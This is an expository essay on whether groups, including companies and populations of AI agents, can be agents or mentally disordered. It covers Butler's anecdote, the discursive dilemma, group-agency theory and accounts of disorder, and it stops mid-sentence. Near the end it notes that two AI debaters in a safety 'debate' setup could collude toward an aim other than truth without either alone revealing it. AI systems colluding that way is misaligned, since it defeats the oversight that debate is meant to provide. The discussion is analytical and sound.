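# Whether a group of people or machines can be mad, and what the comparison with an individual mind shows

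## Butler's question and the argument behind it

Joseph Butler (1692–1752), an English philosopher and bishop, made a well-known statement of the claim that a group of people can go mad in the same sense as one person can. He asked his chaplain why "whole communities and public bodies" might not "be seized with fits of insanity" as individuals are, and added that nothing else could explain most of what we read in history. Later speakers and writers have applied the remark to riots, crusades and religious panics, and people now use the same language about companies, online movements and groups of AI systems that work together.

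People often call a group "mad" only to mean that it is very foolish. Butler seems to have meant more than that, since he offered madness as an explanation. From such an explanation, we should be able to learn what exactly is ill, how an observer could check, and preferably what the group will do next. We can learn none of this from Butler's remark, and finding an argument that provides it takes some work.

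### Where the remark comes from

The anecdote has a single witness, the chaplain Josiah Tucker, who later became Dean of Gloucester. He appears to have first printed it in a footnote to *An humble address and earnest appeal to those respectable personages* (1775), a pamphlet on whether Britain should keep its American colonies or part with them. Tucker published a corrected third edition in 1776 and may have added the note after the first edition, so the 1775 date is only probable. He sets the conversation in Bristol, where Butler was bishop from 1738 to 1750, so the account was printed at least twenty-five years later. By then Butler was dead, and he had asked for his manuscripts to be destroyed.

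Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Butler, Joseph*, an article in the edition of 1860, calls the story "a curious anecdote" and quotes Tucker's account at length. Butler used to walk in his garden for hours on the darkest nights, often with Tucker, and would stop suddenly to ask a question. On one of these walks he asked what security any person has against going insane. He said that physicians knew of none, and that the clergy had nothing to go on from Scripture or reason. Tucker agreed that no one can be sure of keeping his sanity, any more than his life. Butler then asked whether communities could go insane too. Tucker had never considered this and gave no opinion, so Butler answered that public bodies are liable to insanity "equally at least with private persons", and that only this accounts for the greater part of history. Tucker thought little of this "odd conceit" at the time, but admits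 that he had since thought about it a great deal and applied it to many cases.

Butler's opening question limits how much the comparison with an individual can explain. He had just said that nobody knew how to guard against madness in one person, so he had no medical theory to apply to nations. He named a familiar and frightening condition and proposed that it also occurs on a larger scale.

Butler's published work hints at what he may have had in mind, though Tucker doesn't record him explaining it this way. In his sermons on human nature, as Encyclopaedia Britannica summarises them, Butler treats the mind as a "system or constitution" in which the passions and affections are subject to the authority of conscience. Such a mind goes wrong when its parts no longer stay in that order, and a town or a parliament might go wrong in the same way. This is a guess, however, and it fits wickedness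 as well as insanity, since a man whose greed overrules his conscience is not usually ill.

Charles Edwards's later retelling, in *Papal Aggression*, moves the walk from Bristol to Bishop Auckland, in the diocese of Durham, to which Butler moved in 1750, and combines the two questions into one speech. Edwards was writing about the outcry against English Catholics in 1851, which he thought "the casual reader" would take for a fine example of Butler's thesis. The Dean of Westminster kept the scene in Bristol when he lectured nearby, at Clifton. According to Thames Star's *Dean Stanley on National Madness*, a New Zealand newspaper report of April 1878, he declared Butler right and listed the London mobs that followed Lord George Gordon, the governments of the Terror in France, and the Bristol riots of 1831, which had wrecked the ground where Butler walked. The newspaper added that a few years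 of the present symptoms, left unchecked, would make the Dean's words fit parts of New Zealand. It used the diagnosis mainly as a warning and did not predict what those parts would then do.

### A reply from 2011

Butler's remark appeared again in *Rationality Quotes August 2011* (2011), a thread of collected quotations on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning. One commenter answered the "why not" by arguing that groups and persons encode their goals, make plans and update on new information by completely different mechanisms. Both may malfunction, but the commenter thought it better to study how each ought to work and how it fails than to rely on a surface analogy with humans. In the commenter's view, the analogy either means only that both things break sometimes, or it invites people to borrow details from one case for the other, in which case someone will try to predict the ups and downs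 of the economy from mood swings.

This is a good objection, but the commenter concedes more than it may seem. The commenter allows that groups have goals, plans and some way of taking in news, and that this machinery can break. But the commenter denies that, because groups and individual minds can both break, we can learn about one from what we know about the other.

The argument is weakest where it infers that different mechanisms must fail differently. A person using an unfamiliar shower, where the water takes several seconds to respond to the tap, will turn it too far towards hot, then too far towards cold. A shop that orders stock using sales figures a month old will swing between full and empty shelves for the same reason, and in both cases a longer delay tends to make the swings worse. Skin and nerves are nothing like invoices, but the resemblance still supports a forecast because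 it lies in the part of the mechanism that causes the fault. The comparison between a mad person and a mad group could therefore have a third outcome besides the commenter's two, if somebody can identify a shared structure as definite as this delay. Butler named none, and only particular cases can show whether one exists.

### Agents, groups and disorders

Goals, plans and updating are marks of an *agent*, which is a system that has goals, represents its surroundings, and acts on those representations to reach its goals. A driver who wants to catch a train and takes a longer road because she believes the bridge is closed is an agent. A river also takes an indirect route to the sea, but it is not an agent because it does not represent the sea or change course in response to information about where the sea is.

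A *collective* is any set of people or machines whose members affect one another, whether or not it acts as one. Motorway traffic, for example, is a collective with no goals of its own. A *group agent* is a collective that itself meets the conditions for being an agent, with beliefs and goals that can differ from those of its members. The committee that sets a central bank's interest rate is a plausible example. It has an inflation target, publishes a forecast and adjusts the rate accordingly, and the forecast may be a compromise that no member would have written alone. Philosophers disagree about how strict the conditions for being a group agent should be.

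A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore write answers, essays or code. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. An *AI agent* is a language model that is given tools and a task and acts over many steps. If asked to fix a fault in a piece of software, it may read the files, change a line, run the tests, look at the result and try again. Several AI agents that interact form a population, which is a collective and may or may not also be a group agent. Populations and group agents are easy to confuse because each member is already called an agent. A hundred AI agents do not become one large agent just by exchanging messages, any more than a hundred drivers do by sharing a motorway.

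Butler's "insanity" corresponds roughly to what medicine now calls a *mental disorder*: a dysfunction of mental processes that, on most accounts, also harms the person who has it. *Dysfunction* means that a part or process fails to do what it is for. In panic disorder, the body's alarm response occurs repeatedly when no danger is near, and the sufferer may stop leaving the house. This definition distinguishes disorder from error and vice. Somebody whose mind is working properly can still misread a timetable and miss a train, and a swindler may have bad aims without any dysfunction. Theorists dispute what counts as a dysfunction and what counts as harm, and both questions are harder to settle for a committee than for a person.

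### What "the group is mad" may assert

Somebody who calls a group mad may mean that many of its members are ill. The Nation's *National Insanity*, an article from New York that a New Zealand paper reprinted in April 1896, comes closest to this. It retells the Butler story and then looks for the signs by which alienists, the psychiatrists of the day, recognised mania: expectations that experience gives no ground for, disregard of consequences, suspicion of a neighbour, dread of enormous calamities, and distaste for steady work. The article finds them in "large masses of men", among them the crusaders, the French revolutionaries and the Americans who were then clamouring for war. It comes close to including socialism as well, which is a reason to doubt the method, since symptoms defined this loosely will fit most movements that the person applying them dislikes. If the claim is about the members,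 somebody also has to examine them, because a crusader who believed what his priest and all his neighbours told him may have had a perfectly healthy mind.

The claim may instead be that the members are sound but badly organized. In a bank run, each depositor who hears that others are withdrawing has a good reason to withdraw too, and together they bring down a bank that could have paid everyone eventually. The depositors are sane, and no separate group mind wanted the bank to fail. "Mad" here loosely describes an outcome that nobody would have chosen, and the remedy is to change the rules. Deposit insurance, for example, removes the reason to run without changing the depositors.

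Or the speaker may mean that the group itself is an agent and that its own workings are disordered. Suppose a company keeps expanding because of an official sales forecast, and its procedures discard every report that contradicts the forecast, although most of the staff privately know better. We can then ascribe a belief to the company itself, and its process for handling reports is failing. This is the most literal version of Butler's thought. His phrase "public bodies" suits it better than "whole communities" does, since a parliament or a corporation has procedures for deciding and a town often has none.

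In practice it is hard to tell a disordered group agent from a bad arrangement of sound people. Replacing the members with healthier ones should help if the members are ill, but it may well not change the bank run or the company, because the problem in both is how people are connected. Every disordered group agent is presumably also a bad arrangement of its members. The literal reading adds that the arrangement forms an agent with beliefs and goals of its own. This is only a manner of speaking unless it helps us see or predict something we would miss by describing the arrangement alone.

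### The argument in four premises

Butler gave no step-by-step argument, and Tucker did not supply one for him. The following is a reconstruction of what a person has to accept to hold the literal reading and also learn something from it about how groups behave.

1. Some groups are agents.
2. An agent of this kind can be disordered, and not merely mistaken or wicked.
3. Some actual collective failures are disorders of this kind.
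4. These disorders resemble individual illness closely enough for knowledge of the one to help predict the other.

Without premise 1, there is nothing that could have the disorder, and a speaker can only say that the members are ill or the arrangements are bad. Premise 2 is conceptual and requires a standard by which a group's processes can fail at what they are for, rather than work well toward a bad aim or from poor information. If both premises hold, group insanity is possible, which answers Butler's "why might not". Premise 3 adds that it actually occurs. Supporting that claim takes evidence about particular failures, including evidence against more ordinary explanations of them.

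The LessWrong commenter attacks premise 4, which is logically independent of the others. Groups could be agents that can become disordered and often do, even if their disorders develop quite differently from any known illness in individual people. It would then be true that some groups are mad, but knowing this would not help us predict what they do.

The Nation offers an early attempt at premise 4. The article claims that the first sign of recovery from madness, in a nation or an individual, is that people start to consider consequences. Its evidence is that Joinville, a French nobleman, refused his king's call to go on another crusade because royal officers had impoverished his people while he was away on the previous one. But one man's refusal does not show that a nation is recovering, and a sane man who had underestimated the harm would have changed his mind in the same way. The example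 fits ordinary learning at least as well as it fits national madness, so it cannot support one explanation over the other.

Butler's own claim is stronger than the four premises. He says that groups are *at least* as liable to insanity as persons, which is a claim about rates, though nobody in his day had counted either. He says that insanity accounts for the major part of history, where premise 3 needs only some cases. And with "nothing but this principle" he claims that no other explanation works. This is the boldest part of the remark and the easiest to refute, because one adequate rival explanation of an event defeats it for that event. Fear, greed, bad information and real conflicts of interest are all possible rivals. The Bristol riots of 1831, which the Dean of Westminster put down to madness, broke out after the House of Lords rejected a bill to widen the vote. Anger at that decision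 explains much of why people rioted, so premise 3 needs support from other cases.

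## When a group counts as an agent with goals of its own

Premise 1 of the reconstructed argument is that some groups are agents. A group agent can have beliefs and goals that its members do not share, so a court is not an agent merely because each of its judges has beliefs and aims. The best-known argument that groups can have such beliefs and goals starts from a puzzle about voting.

### Three judges and a contract

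Three judges have to decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, she is liable if the contract forbade a certain act and she did it. Judge A believes both. Judge B agrees that the contract forbade the act but thinks she never did it. Judge C thinks she did it but that the contract allowed it.

| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did she do it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
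| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a mistake in logic, yet a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority rejects liability. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, an online post that sets out the contract case, points out that panels of experts face the same difficulty.

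The court has two obvious options. It can vote on the two conditions and deduce the verdict, which means finding her liable although two of the three judges think she is not. Or it can vote only on liability and find her not liable, but then it can give consistent reasons only by denying one of the conditions, each of which two judges accept. Because the majority's answers to the three questions contradict one another, the court can answer all three consistently only by holding a view that most of its members reject.

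The same procedure does not always favour the same side. In Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence *or* if somebody forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only the bad evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. The appellant wins a retrial by two to one if the judges vote on the conclusion, but gets none if they vote on each ground separately, because each ground loses by two to one.

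List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing majority voting with another systematic method does not solve the problem in general. Roughly, a systematic method decides each question only from the members' answers to it, and uses the same rule for every question. If such a method accepts any consistent opinions the members may hold and gives every member equal weight, some pattern of votes will make the group contradict itself or leave a question open.

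A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these demands. It could let one member decide everything, but then the group's opinions would just be that member's. If it wants to keep its members equal, it can infer its answers to some questions from its answers to others, as the court does when it deduces liability from the two conditions. The group's view on a question may then differ from what its members think. List (2021) notes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that in extreme cases no member holds the group's view. Suppose that liability had three conditions and each of the three judges rejected a different one. Each condition would pass by two votes to one, and the court would find the defendant liable although all three judges believed she was not.

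This shows that a group's official judgements can differ from its members', but not that the group is an agent. A spreadsheet could apply the court's rule to the three votes and print the same verdict, and nobody would say it believed anything about the contract. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which reports an empirical test of the argument, concludes that the dilemma does not reveal a break between a group's attitudes and its members'. On this account, it shows only that we expect more consistency from a person than from majority voting, which is a matter of how to design institutions. Showing that the court is an agent would require showing that it has goals and acts on its judgements to reach them.

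### Attributing beliefs and goals in order to predict

List's conditions for being an agent are beliefs, goals, and the ability to act on those beliefs to reach those goals. None of these requires a brain, and List thinks that biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all meet the conditions. He suggests that we can view a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures.

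Nobody can see a company's goals directly, so we need a test for whether it has any. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one based on the *intentional stance*, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do what it ought to do given them. In his view, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. The stance helps us predict that a neighbour who sees dark clouds will take in the washing, but it adds nothing for a volcano, whose behaviour we predict better from pressure and the properties of rock.

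For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to being an agent, whereas List treats it as good evidence that the three conditions hold. The difference matters little as long as the predictions succeed. But if they succeeded for only a month, and by luck, List could say that the group had never been an agent.

List also draws an argument for group agency from the social sciences. Economists explain firms' behaviour by attributing goals to them, and many scholars of international relations do the same for states, as when they model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If we cannot explain what these bodies do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think that they really are agents, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we cannot explain in any other way. List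 excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, and also workers on strike and villagers who together provide a public good, because the agents in those cases are still the individuals. A group whose members quarrel can still count as an agent if it acts as a unit.

Members of a group can feel that its goals differ from their own. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, an article on what acting within a group feels like, describes a university administrator, a composite of several real people, who cares about diversity and student welfare. After racist graffiti appears and legislators threaten to cut her office's funding, the university announces a "Day of Diversity" and some minor cuts. She finds the response oddly remote from the problem. The article argues that members often find a group's goals hard to see, hard to revise, and simpler than their own values. Her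 experience fits the idea that the university is an agent with its own goals, but she could feel just as estranged if a few senior colleagues had overruled her, so her experience does not show which happened.

### One decision-maker in place of many

What counts as "indispensable" is largely a matter of judgement. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) make the idea more exact by treating a group as one agent when a simple causal model with a single goal-directed decision-maker faithfully summarises the detailed model of all its members. Like Dennett, they look only at behaviour, and they do not claim that agency consists only of behaviour.

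A causal model consists of variables and the effects they have on one another, and it can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. In a *causal game*, some of the variables are decisions and others measure how well each decision-maker does. The framework also distinguishes a decision from the rule that produces it. For example, a person might decide to take an umbrella this morning because her rule is to take one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 40 per cent. Goals can be detected from the rules, because someone with a goal will change her rule when her circumstances change.

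A decision rule belongs to an agent with a certain goal if the rule is a rational response, given that goal, in every circumstance the model allows. The goal is a *utility function*, which scores each outcome. The paper's main standard of rationality is *best response*, which means choosing the rule with the highest expected score while taking everyone else's rules as fixed.

This definition counts everything as an agent. We can give a signpost a utility function that scores every outcome five. Whatever the signpost does then earns the highest possible score, so it is perfectly rational. The same is true of any object, and it predicts nothing about what the object will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two circumstances. This excludes the signpost but not a weathervane, which turns with the wind and can be given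 the same constant score. A useful attribution has to name a goal that rules out some behaviour, so that observing that behaviour could prove the attribution wrong.

A translation states which of the members' variables each variable in the simple model stands for, and which change to the simple model corresponds to a given change among the members. We can make a change among the members, work out the result in the detailed model and summarise it, or we can translate the change first and work out the result in the simple model. The summary is faithful if both routes give the same answer for every permitted change. To state this formally, suppose *V* and *V\** are the variables of the detailed and the simple model, τ translates their values, and ω translates the changes. Then the distribution of τ(*V*) under *y* must equal the distribution of *V\** under ω(*y*) for every permitted change *y*.

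The definition is demanding mainly because it includes how a group responds to changes. An observer can make up a goal afterwards to fit almost any record of past behaviour, but predicting how a group will respond when somebody alters its incentives is much harder.

The *actor-critic* method, a common design in reinforcement learning, illustrates this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here one part of the program, the actor, chooses an action, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only for the highest prediction and the critic aims only to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward.

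Suppose a reward arrives 10 per cent of the time in a cold room and 90 per cent of the time in a warm one. Pressing a button makes the room warm 70 per cent of the time, and leaving it alone does so 20 per cent of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for pressing and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for not pressing, so the actor presses. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor leaves the button alone. A single agent seeking the reward would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of the probabilities in their one-step version, so the actor and critic can be accurately modelled there as a single agent. That model also explains why the system tends to manipulate the state of the room, although a standard analysis of the actor and the critic finds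 no incentive to do so in either.

Conversely, they prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member keeps following the same rule even if the other members' rules or the payoffs change. The proof assumes that the summary keeps all the information on which the supposed agent would act, and that every change in the simple model has a counterpart among the members. For example, a row of traffic lights on fixed timers may look well coordinated, but it doesn't respond to an accident, so there is no response that a goal of the whole row could explain.

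### Which voting methods turn a country into an agent

Real groups will rarely fit a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely some simulated groups fit one. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen gains from their own country's pollution but loses from the world's total. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. They then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the votes would settle.

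The simple model has five decision-makers and no citizens. Each country has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, and a neural network learns how changes in the citizens' tastes alter that function. After training on 1,000 such changes, the network made predictions for 500 new ones. The baseline always predicted the original result, whatever the change.

| Voting method | Improvement on the baseline | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents |
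|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility. The method's high score is expected, because a country that votes this way provably behaves exactly as one agent. The remaining error comes from the network's estimates. The experimenters call the method unrealistic and use it as a simple check.

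Median voting is more informative, because a single utility function was not guaranteed to describe a country that takes the middle vote. The agent model still removed nearly nine tenths of the baseline's error, and it didn't require any citizen to share the goals it attributed to the country.

Under the random-dictator method, the country picks one citizen by lot and does what that citizen prefers. When the country decided this way, treating it as an agent with steady preferences gave worse predictions than ignoring the tax or campaign. Each decision is goal-directed, since it serves the chosen citizen's preferences, but those preferences change with each draw. The result shows that a steady goal is hard to learn for such a country, although a better model might make it possible.

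The percentages do not transfer to real countries, because the citizens are invented, always vote rationally, and have preferences of a simple form that the experimenters chose. But the experiment does make whether a group is an agent a matter of degree, which an observer can judge by comparing errors. It also suggests that the answer depends on how the group decides, since the citizens' preferences came from the same ranges under all three methods.

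Shared goals are not enough to make a group a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who want the same thing and who each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither can do better by switching alone, so they can get stuck with the lower payoff. A single agent controlling both choices would never get stuck this way. The pair becomes equivalent to one agent if each assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1.

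### Two objections

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks we can make sense of group action without group agents. When two people say "we painted the house", they mean that each of them helped paint it, and no third agent called "we" was involved. Bratman's review of Ludwig's 2017 book, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, describes how Ludwig extends this approach to mobs, corporations and nation states.

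In the discursive dilemma, a court can find a defendant liable when most of its judges think otherwise. This looks like a counterexample to Ludwig's analysis, but Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, answers that the argument works only against a simplified version of it. One possible reply to the dilemma is that the judges voted on two conditions, and a rule that everybody accepts makes those votes count as a finding of liability. This explanation mentions only people, votes and a rule, and it doesn't require any judge to believe that the defendant is liable.

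Defenders of group agents can grant much of this. List agrees that the members' attitudes may fully determine the group's, but he argues that they need not do so question by question, so a poll of the judges on liability would mislead us about the verdict. Others argue for a stronger conclusion. Michael Bratman has tried to construct the agency of institutions out of individuals and the small-scale ways they act together, and *Bratman on institutional agency* objects that his construction leaves out things we need when we judge what institutions believe and do.

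This disagreement makes little difference to the predictions. The five-country model would be just as accurate if Ludwig were correct, and it would still save an observer from tracking 1,000 citizens. Without an advantage like this, calling the group an agent would add nothing to a description of its members and their rules.

Another objection is that a company presumably has no conscious experience. Some philosophers hold that only conscious beings have beliefs and intentions in the full sense, and that a company has them only in the way a page of print has meaning, because somebody interprets it. If they are right, a company cannot be accountable as a person can, and it makes little sense to be angry with the company itself.

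List agrees that companies almost certainly lack experience. He argues that consciousness seems to require highly integrated processing with massive internal feedback, as in a mammal's cortex, and that nothing in a corporation resembles this. In 2021, he thought that AI systems lacked consciousness too. But he denies that responsibility depends on consciousness. An agent is fit to bear responsibility if it can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. A company with a working ethics committee may meet these conditions. Without consciousness, however, it has no moral importance for its own sake, so any rights we give it should serve the people and animals that do.

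List illustrates the stakes with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, which one commentator called "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. If the company itself could bear responsibility, a court could have punished it directly, but if only conscious beings can, nobody bears the remaining blame.

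Whether a group is conscious matters a great deal for blame, punishment and rights, but hardly at all for predicting what the group will do. A ferry company that cuts its safety checks to save money will probably cut them again when money is short, whether or not it feels anything. If a mental disorder has to harm the one who has it, consciousness could still matter to whether a group is mad, because it isn't obvious what can harm a thing that feels nothing.

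### Companies, markets, movements and AI models

By these criteria, most companies have goals that could go wrong, and so does an AI agent working on a task. A market does not, except perhaps as a figure of speech, and a leaderless online movement usually does not either. Many copies of one AI model share such a goal only if something makes them act as a single agent.

A typical company meets all three of List's conditions. Its accounts and forecasts represent the world, its budget sets targets, and it hires, borrows and sues to reach them. It also tends to pass the test of changed circumstances. If the price of steel doubles, we can predict that a car maker will look for cheaper suppliers or use less steel, without knowing which employee will suggest it. Some companies, such as shell companies that only carry out their owners' instructions, have no goals of their own. When a company does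 have its own goals, they can go wrong in ways that the staff may notice but be unable to correct, as when a sales target rewards selling people things they do not need.

A *market* is harder to classify because it can look purposeful. Under textbook conditions, competitive trade distributes goods as a planner would to get the greatest total gain from trade. A model that treats the market as a single agent would then predict the result, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets among the groups to which we may intuitively ascribe agency. The resemblance ends when those conditions fail. If factories can pollute a river for free, for example, the market won't restrain them as the planner would. A market also contains nothing like a target that it acts to restore. Prices carry information about scarcity, but traders use that information for their own purposes. A market can therefore produce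 an outcome that nobody wants without any goal of its own having gone wrong, and the same is true of the bank run.

In a leaderless online movement, thousands of people may post under one slogan and react to one another all day. Because they interact, we cannot rule out in advance that they form an agent. But such a movement usually has no procedure for settling what it believes. Most of its posts may support each step of an argument while most reject the conclusion, and nobody is responsible for noticing the inconsistency. Its direction may also depend on whichever post happens to spread that week, much as a country's would if it picked a dictator by lot. List's treatment of strikes suggests that we should look for the goals in the participants. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action*, however, allows that some mobs, crowds and riots may be group agents. A movement probably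 comes closer to being one as it acquires moderators, a treasury and votes that bind its supporters.

Deciding whether a single AI model has goals of its own requires the same care. A language model that nobody is using has no task to pursue. An AI agent repairing a program has a record of the files it has read, a goal from the request, and the means to act, so it plausibly meets List's conditions. But that goal belongs to the task, and the same model may write an advertisement for one customer and a complaint about that advertisement for another. Training may also leave a model with tendencies that persist across tasks. Whether these amount to a stable goal depends on how consistently they appear over many attempts.

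*Many copies of one model* share whatever tendencies training gave them, but copies that each answer a different customer are no more a single agent than identical calculators are. Even when copies share a goal, they may have read different things and formed different expectations, so they can end up with a result that a single agent would have avoided, as the two agents who both chose 0 did. They come closer to being one agent if they divide up the work, keep common records and revise a common plan. They might also do so without communicating, if each copy expects the others to reason as it does. Jørgensen and colleagues note that standards of rationality other than best response may suit agents that interact with copies of themselves, but they have not yet run their test on language models. To do so, an experimenter could change the incentives or information of a few copies and see whether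 the rest adjust as they would if all the copies were following a single plan.

The answer matters in practice for a safety method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that each exposes the other's errors. The method relies on the two being real opponents. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if the two colluded, they would in effect form a collective agent with some aim other than the truth. Examining each debater separately might not reveal that aim, just as examining the actor or the critic alone would not have revealed that together they pursue the reward.

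## Whether a group can have a mental disorder

Premise 2 of the reconstructed argument is that a group agent can be disordered, not merely mistaken or wicked. A typical company has goals and acts on them. Whether it can also be mentally ill depends on what mental illness is, and psychiatrists and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 2013, defines a mental disorder as a serious disturbance in how an individual thinks, behaves or manages emotions, and attributes it to some dysfunction in the processes behind mental life. The association wrote the manual for clinicians who treat one person at a time, and a company is not an individual in the sense it intended. But the definition doesn't explain why a group's processes could not fail in the same way. We have to look for a reason in theories of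 what makes any condition a disorder.

### Three accounts of disorder

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) sets out the main definitions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines a disease as an internal state that reduces some functional ability below the level typical for members of the species of the same age and sex. A function is a contribution to survival or reproduction, and the comparison group is the *reference class*. By this definition, a forty-year-old woman whose kidneys filter half as much blood as is typical at her age has a disease, whatever anyone thinks. Boorse wanted a definition free of value judgements. His critics reply that the choice of reference class is arbitrary, and that the definition gives no way to distinguish a defect from a mere difference.

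If we judge a company by comparing it with similar companies, we have to decide which companies count as similar. Suppose an airline takes thirty days to act on a warning from its mechanics, while other airlines take five and hospitals take sixty. The airline is slow compared with other airlines but quick compared with hospitals, which also have lives in their care. Biology gives us some reason to compare people by species, age and sex, but we have no comparable reason to class the airline with other airlines rather than with other large employers or other firms of its age. Some groups, such as the United Nations, are the only one of their kind and so have no class. Survival is also an awkward standard, because a company's end can be a success. Builders sometimes set up a company to construct a single bridge and dissolve it when the bridge opens.

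Jerome Wakefield's *harmful dysfunction* account relies on evolution instead of statistics. In his view, a condition is a mental disorder if and only if it meets two requirements. It must harm the person or deprive them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture. It must also result from some internal mechanism being unable to perform its natural function. A natural function is an effect that helps explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists and has the structure it has. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so a quiet heart that pumps well is healthy.

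Critics of Wakefield's account object that we know too little about how natural selection shaped the mind, and that some disorders may come from a healthy trait in an unsuitable environment. In *Defining Mental Disorder*, Wakefield replies to such critics chapter by chapter.

Something like natural selection may have produced companies' audit departments. Companies copy procedures from successful rivals, and companies with ruinous procedures tend to disappear. We could say that the function of an audit department is whatever effect led companies to adopt and keep such departments. This definition doesn't depend on what anyone thinks audits ought to achieve, but the function it identifies may differ from the one in the company's handbook. If audit departments spread because they satisfy regulators and insurers, a department that never catches a fraud may still be performing its function.

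On other accounts, identifying a disorder requires judging that a condition is bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mental Illness* lists whether this is so among the field's central questions. Bernard Gert and Charles Culver define a mental malady as a condition of a person, other than their rational beliefs and desires, that causes suffering or raises the risk of an evil such as death, pain, disability or loss of freedom. The condition must also have no "distinct sustaining cause", which excludes, for example, the misery of a prisoner who would recover once released. Derek Bolton emphasizes distress that a person cannot manage or that disables them. According to *Mental disorders are not brain disorders*, we first recognize that something is wrong because a person breaches norms of belief, reasoning, emotion, morality or social life.

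A company can certainly breach norms of belief and reasoning, but it is less clear that it can suffer. If List is right that companies lack experience, no company feels distress. Even in people, though, distress is not essential to a disorder. According to the DSM-5, disorders are *usually* associated with distress or disability, and someone in a manic state may feel wonderful while she spends her savings. A company without feelings can likewise lose the money, staff or licence it needs to reach its goals.

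*Towards a Less Ideal Theory About Well-being* discusses an argument by the philosopher Eric Wiland that a group's well-being is more complicated than the sum or average of its members' well-being. An orchestra may play better than ever while its players wear themselves out. It therefore makes sense to speak of harm to the group itself, but somebody has to decide what counts as going well for the group. The conductor, the players and the city that pays for the orchestra may disagree.

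### From quarrelling couples to sick groups

Psychiatrists have argued about whether a disorder can belong to more than one person. Lebow (2015) recalls in *Relational Diagnosis* that Lyman Wynne, David Reiss and colleagues campaigned in the 1980s and 1990s to add relational diagnoses to the DSM. A relational disorder would be a lasting and painful pattern of feelings, behaviour and perceptions between people in an important relationship, such as a marriage. Heyman, Slep and colleagues point out in *Relationship problems and the DSM* that DSM-IV, the manual's fourth edition, covered partner abuse and similar problems only with "V-codes", which are for matters that may need a clinician's attention. The manual gave no criteria for diagnosing these problems.

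The 2002 Deseret News article *Psychiatrists debate relationship mental illnesses* covered the dispute, in which Reiss and Michael First, an editor of the manual, argued for a new category. According to First, spouses who clash violently may divorce and then have normal relationships with other people, and a parent may abuse one child but not another. He said the disorder is in the relationship, because we see nothing when we look at either person alone.

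This inference is too quick, because one spouse may have a weakness that only a certain kind of partner brings out. A peanut allergy, similarly, belongs to the woman who has it, even though she is well until she eats a peanut. First would need cases in which the destructive pattern persists although neither spouse has such a weakness. He would also need to rule out outside pressures such as poverty, though the psychiatrist Alison Heru notes that some relationships function well in spite of adversity.

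Opponents worried about where the category would end. Bedirhan Ustun of the World Health Organization said that road rage could count as a relational disorder between a person and traffic. Robert Spitzer, another former editor of the manual, thought that calling such problems disorders would abandon the medical model, in which illnesses belong to individuals. Paul McHugh of Johns Hopkins University said that when normal people make mistakes in arithmetic, we look for the problem in the arithmetic and not in their brains. In a later debate, MDedge's *Relational diagnoses and DSM*, Heru argued that including a problem in the DSM labels it a disease and implies something about its cause. Her opponent, Marianne Wamboldt, replied that the manual's entry on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder only described behaviour.

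The campaign failed. The DSM-5 does list relational problems, but in a chapter of conditions that it expressly says are not mental disorders.

The philosopher Ginger Hoffman takes up the matter in *Collectively ill* (2019). She suspects that the campaign failed partly because of "ontological concerns", which are doubts about what sort of thing could have a disorder that no single person has. Building on earlier work by Wakefield and by the philosopher Christian Perring, she offers what her subtitle calls a preliminary case that groups can have psychiatric disorders. Spelled out step by step, a case of this kind needs at least five premises:

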